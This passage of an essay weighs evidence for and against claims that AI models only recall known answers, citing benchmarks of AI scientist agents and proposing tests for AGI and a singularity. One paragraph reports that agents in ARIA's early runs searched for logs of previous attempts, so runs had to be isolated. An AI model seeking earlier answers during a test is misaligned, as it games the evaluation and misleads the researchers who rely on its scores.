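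The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when given five attempts. It did better when it chose its own experiments than when they were chosen at random, so it was using the results to decide what to try. It usually failed when a world had something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gave slightly worse explanations, apparently because it settled on a formula early and kept adjusting it.

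A store of known answers should achieve far less than half. But the physicists based the worlds on existing ideas, such as dark matter and forces that fade quickly with distance, so someone who thinks the models only recall could argue that they recognised the type of law. Worlds based on ideas that appear in no textbook would be a stricter test.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a similar experiment. ARIA's system, Albert, had up to 24 hours to work out about five secret rules in each of five worlds. Scores rose sharply over six months. GPT-5.5 found every rule in the chemistry world, but in ecology, physics and genetics there were some rules that no model found. The scoring didn't penalise wrong rules, which made a high score somewhat easier to reach.

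In early runs, the agents looked for logs of previous attempts, so ARIA had to isolate each run. A clean test therefore requires both private questions and training data that outsiders can search. Some open models allow such searches, but the leading commercial ones don't.

### Results that would separate the views on AGI

Testing for lasting learning takes a longer experiment. Researchers could have an agent do one job for six months, then compare it with an identical model on its first day and with a person who started when the agent did. ARIA tried a much smaller version, in which agents designing materials could pass general advice to later runs, and found surprisingly little benefit.

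| Observation | Recall argument predicts | Opponents predict | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model limited to 1911 looks for general relativity | Fails even with Einstein's assumptions | Succeeds, at least with some help | Later facts leaked into training |
| Private problems of a new kind, with searchable training data | Scores near guessing | Scores well above guessing | Success on new examples of a familiar kind |
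| Six months in one job | Early gains, then none | Gains continue, as a person's do | Gains come from notes that people wrote |
| The ten tasks at the end of 2027 | Few completed | At least eight completed | Six or seven completed |

Opponents of the recall argument disagree among themselves about the third row, since a model can reason well without learning on the job. If models continue to fail at learning on the job, that would count against the view that better notes and larger context windows will lead to AGI, but it would not show that the models' reasoning was recall.

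The strongest evidence against the claim that large language models can reach general intelligence would be a repeated pattern in which models score near 100% on each new test within months, then fall close to guessing on the next kind of problem, even when people find it no harder. Each success would then look like the result of targeted practice. One such drop could be due to chance or a faulty test, but five in a row would be hard to dismiss as a temporary gap in ability.

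### Results that would separate the views on a singularity

AI could pass every test in that table without improving itself for long. To test for sustained self-improvement, researchers would give equal numbers of processors to two research programmes, one directed by people and one by AI alone, and score both on problems that neither chose. The experiment should run through several generations of models, because a single useful discovery can come from luck.

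Current examples fall well short of this. The News International describes an experiment in which Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and can do a week's worth of human work overnight, but physicists built the experiment and chose its purpose. Sky News Arabia reports that ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, but people then spent weeks checking it. If checking always takes that long, faster drafting will not speed up research much.

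| Observation | Recall argument predicts | Believers in a singularity predict | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research without human direction | Progress stalls once known ideas run out | Progress matches or beats the human-led programme | Gains only on tasks with automatic checks |
| Time between equal gains in ability | Stays the same or grows | Keeps shrinking over several generations | Shrinks once, after a new tool arrives |
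| The wider economy | Changes slowly | Growth far above any past rate | Many job losses but ordinary growth |

Optimists already have to explain why AI has not brought faster economic growth or large job losses. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the absence of these economic effects more puzzling. Their absence counts against anyone who said they would be visible by now, but not against Todd and most other forecasters, who did not expect them yet.

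Critics' predictions also need dates and thresholds. *zeshen's Shortform* quotes a sceptic's bet that the economy will stay normal, with conditions such as the richest 1% receiving less than 35% of income and graduates still earning at least 30% more than people who finished only high school. These figures are easy to check, but taxes or a recession could also change them, and a company could have a self-improving system for some time before it affected anyone's wages. The pace at which AI does research without human help would test the singularity claim more directly.

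The forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 is a useful test because that date is so near. If people are still choosing the experiments at the end of 2028, and progress is no faster than in 2026, the forecast will have been wrong about more than timing. If AI-led programmes are outpacing human-led ones by then, and each generation arrives sooner than the last, the recall argument will have been wrong about the question on which its defenders were most confident.
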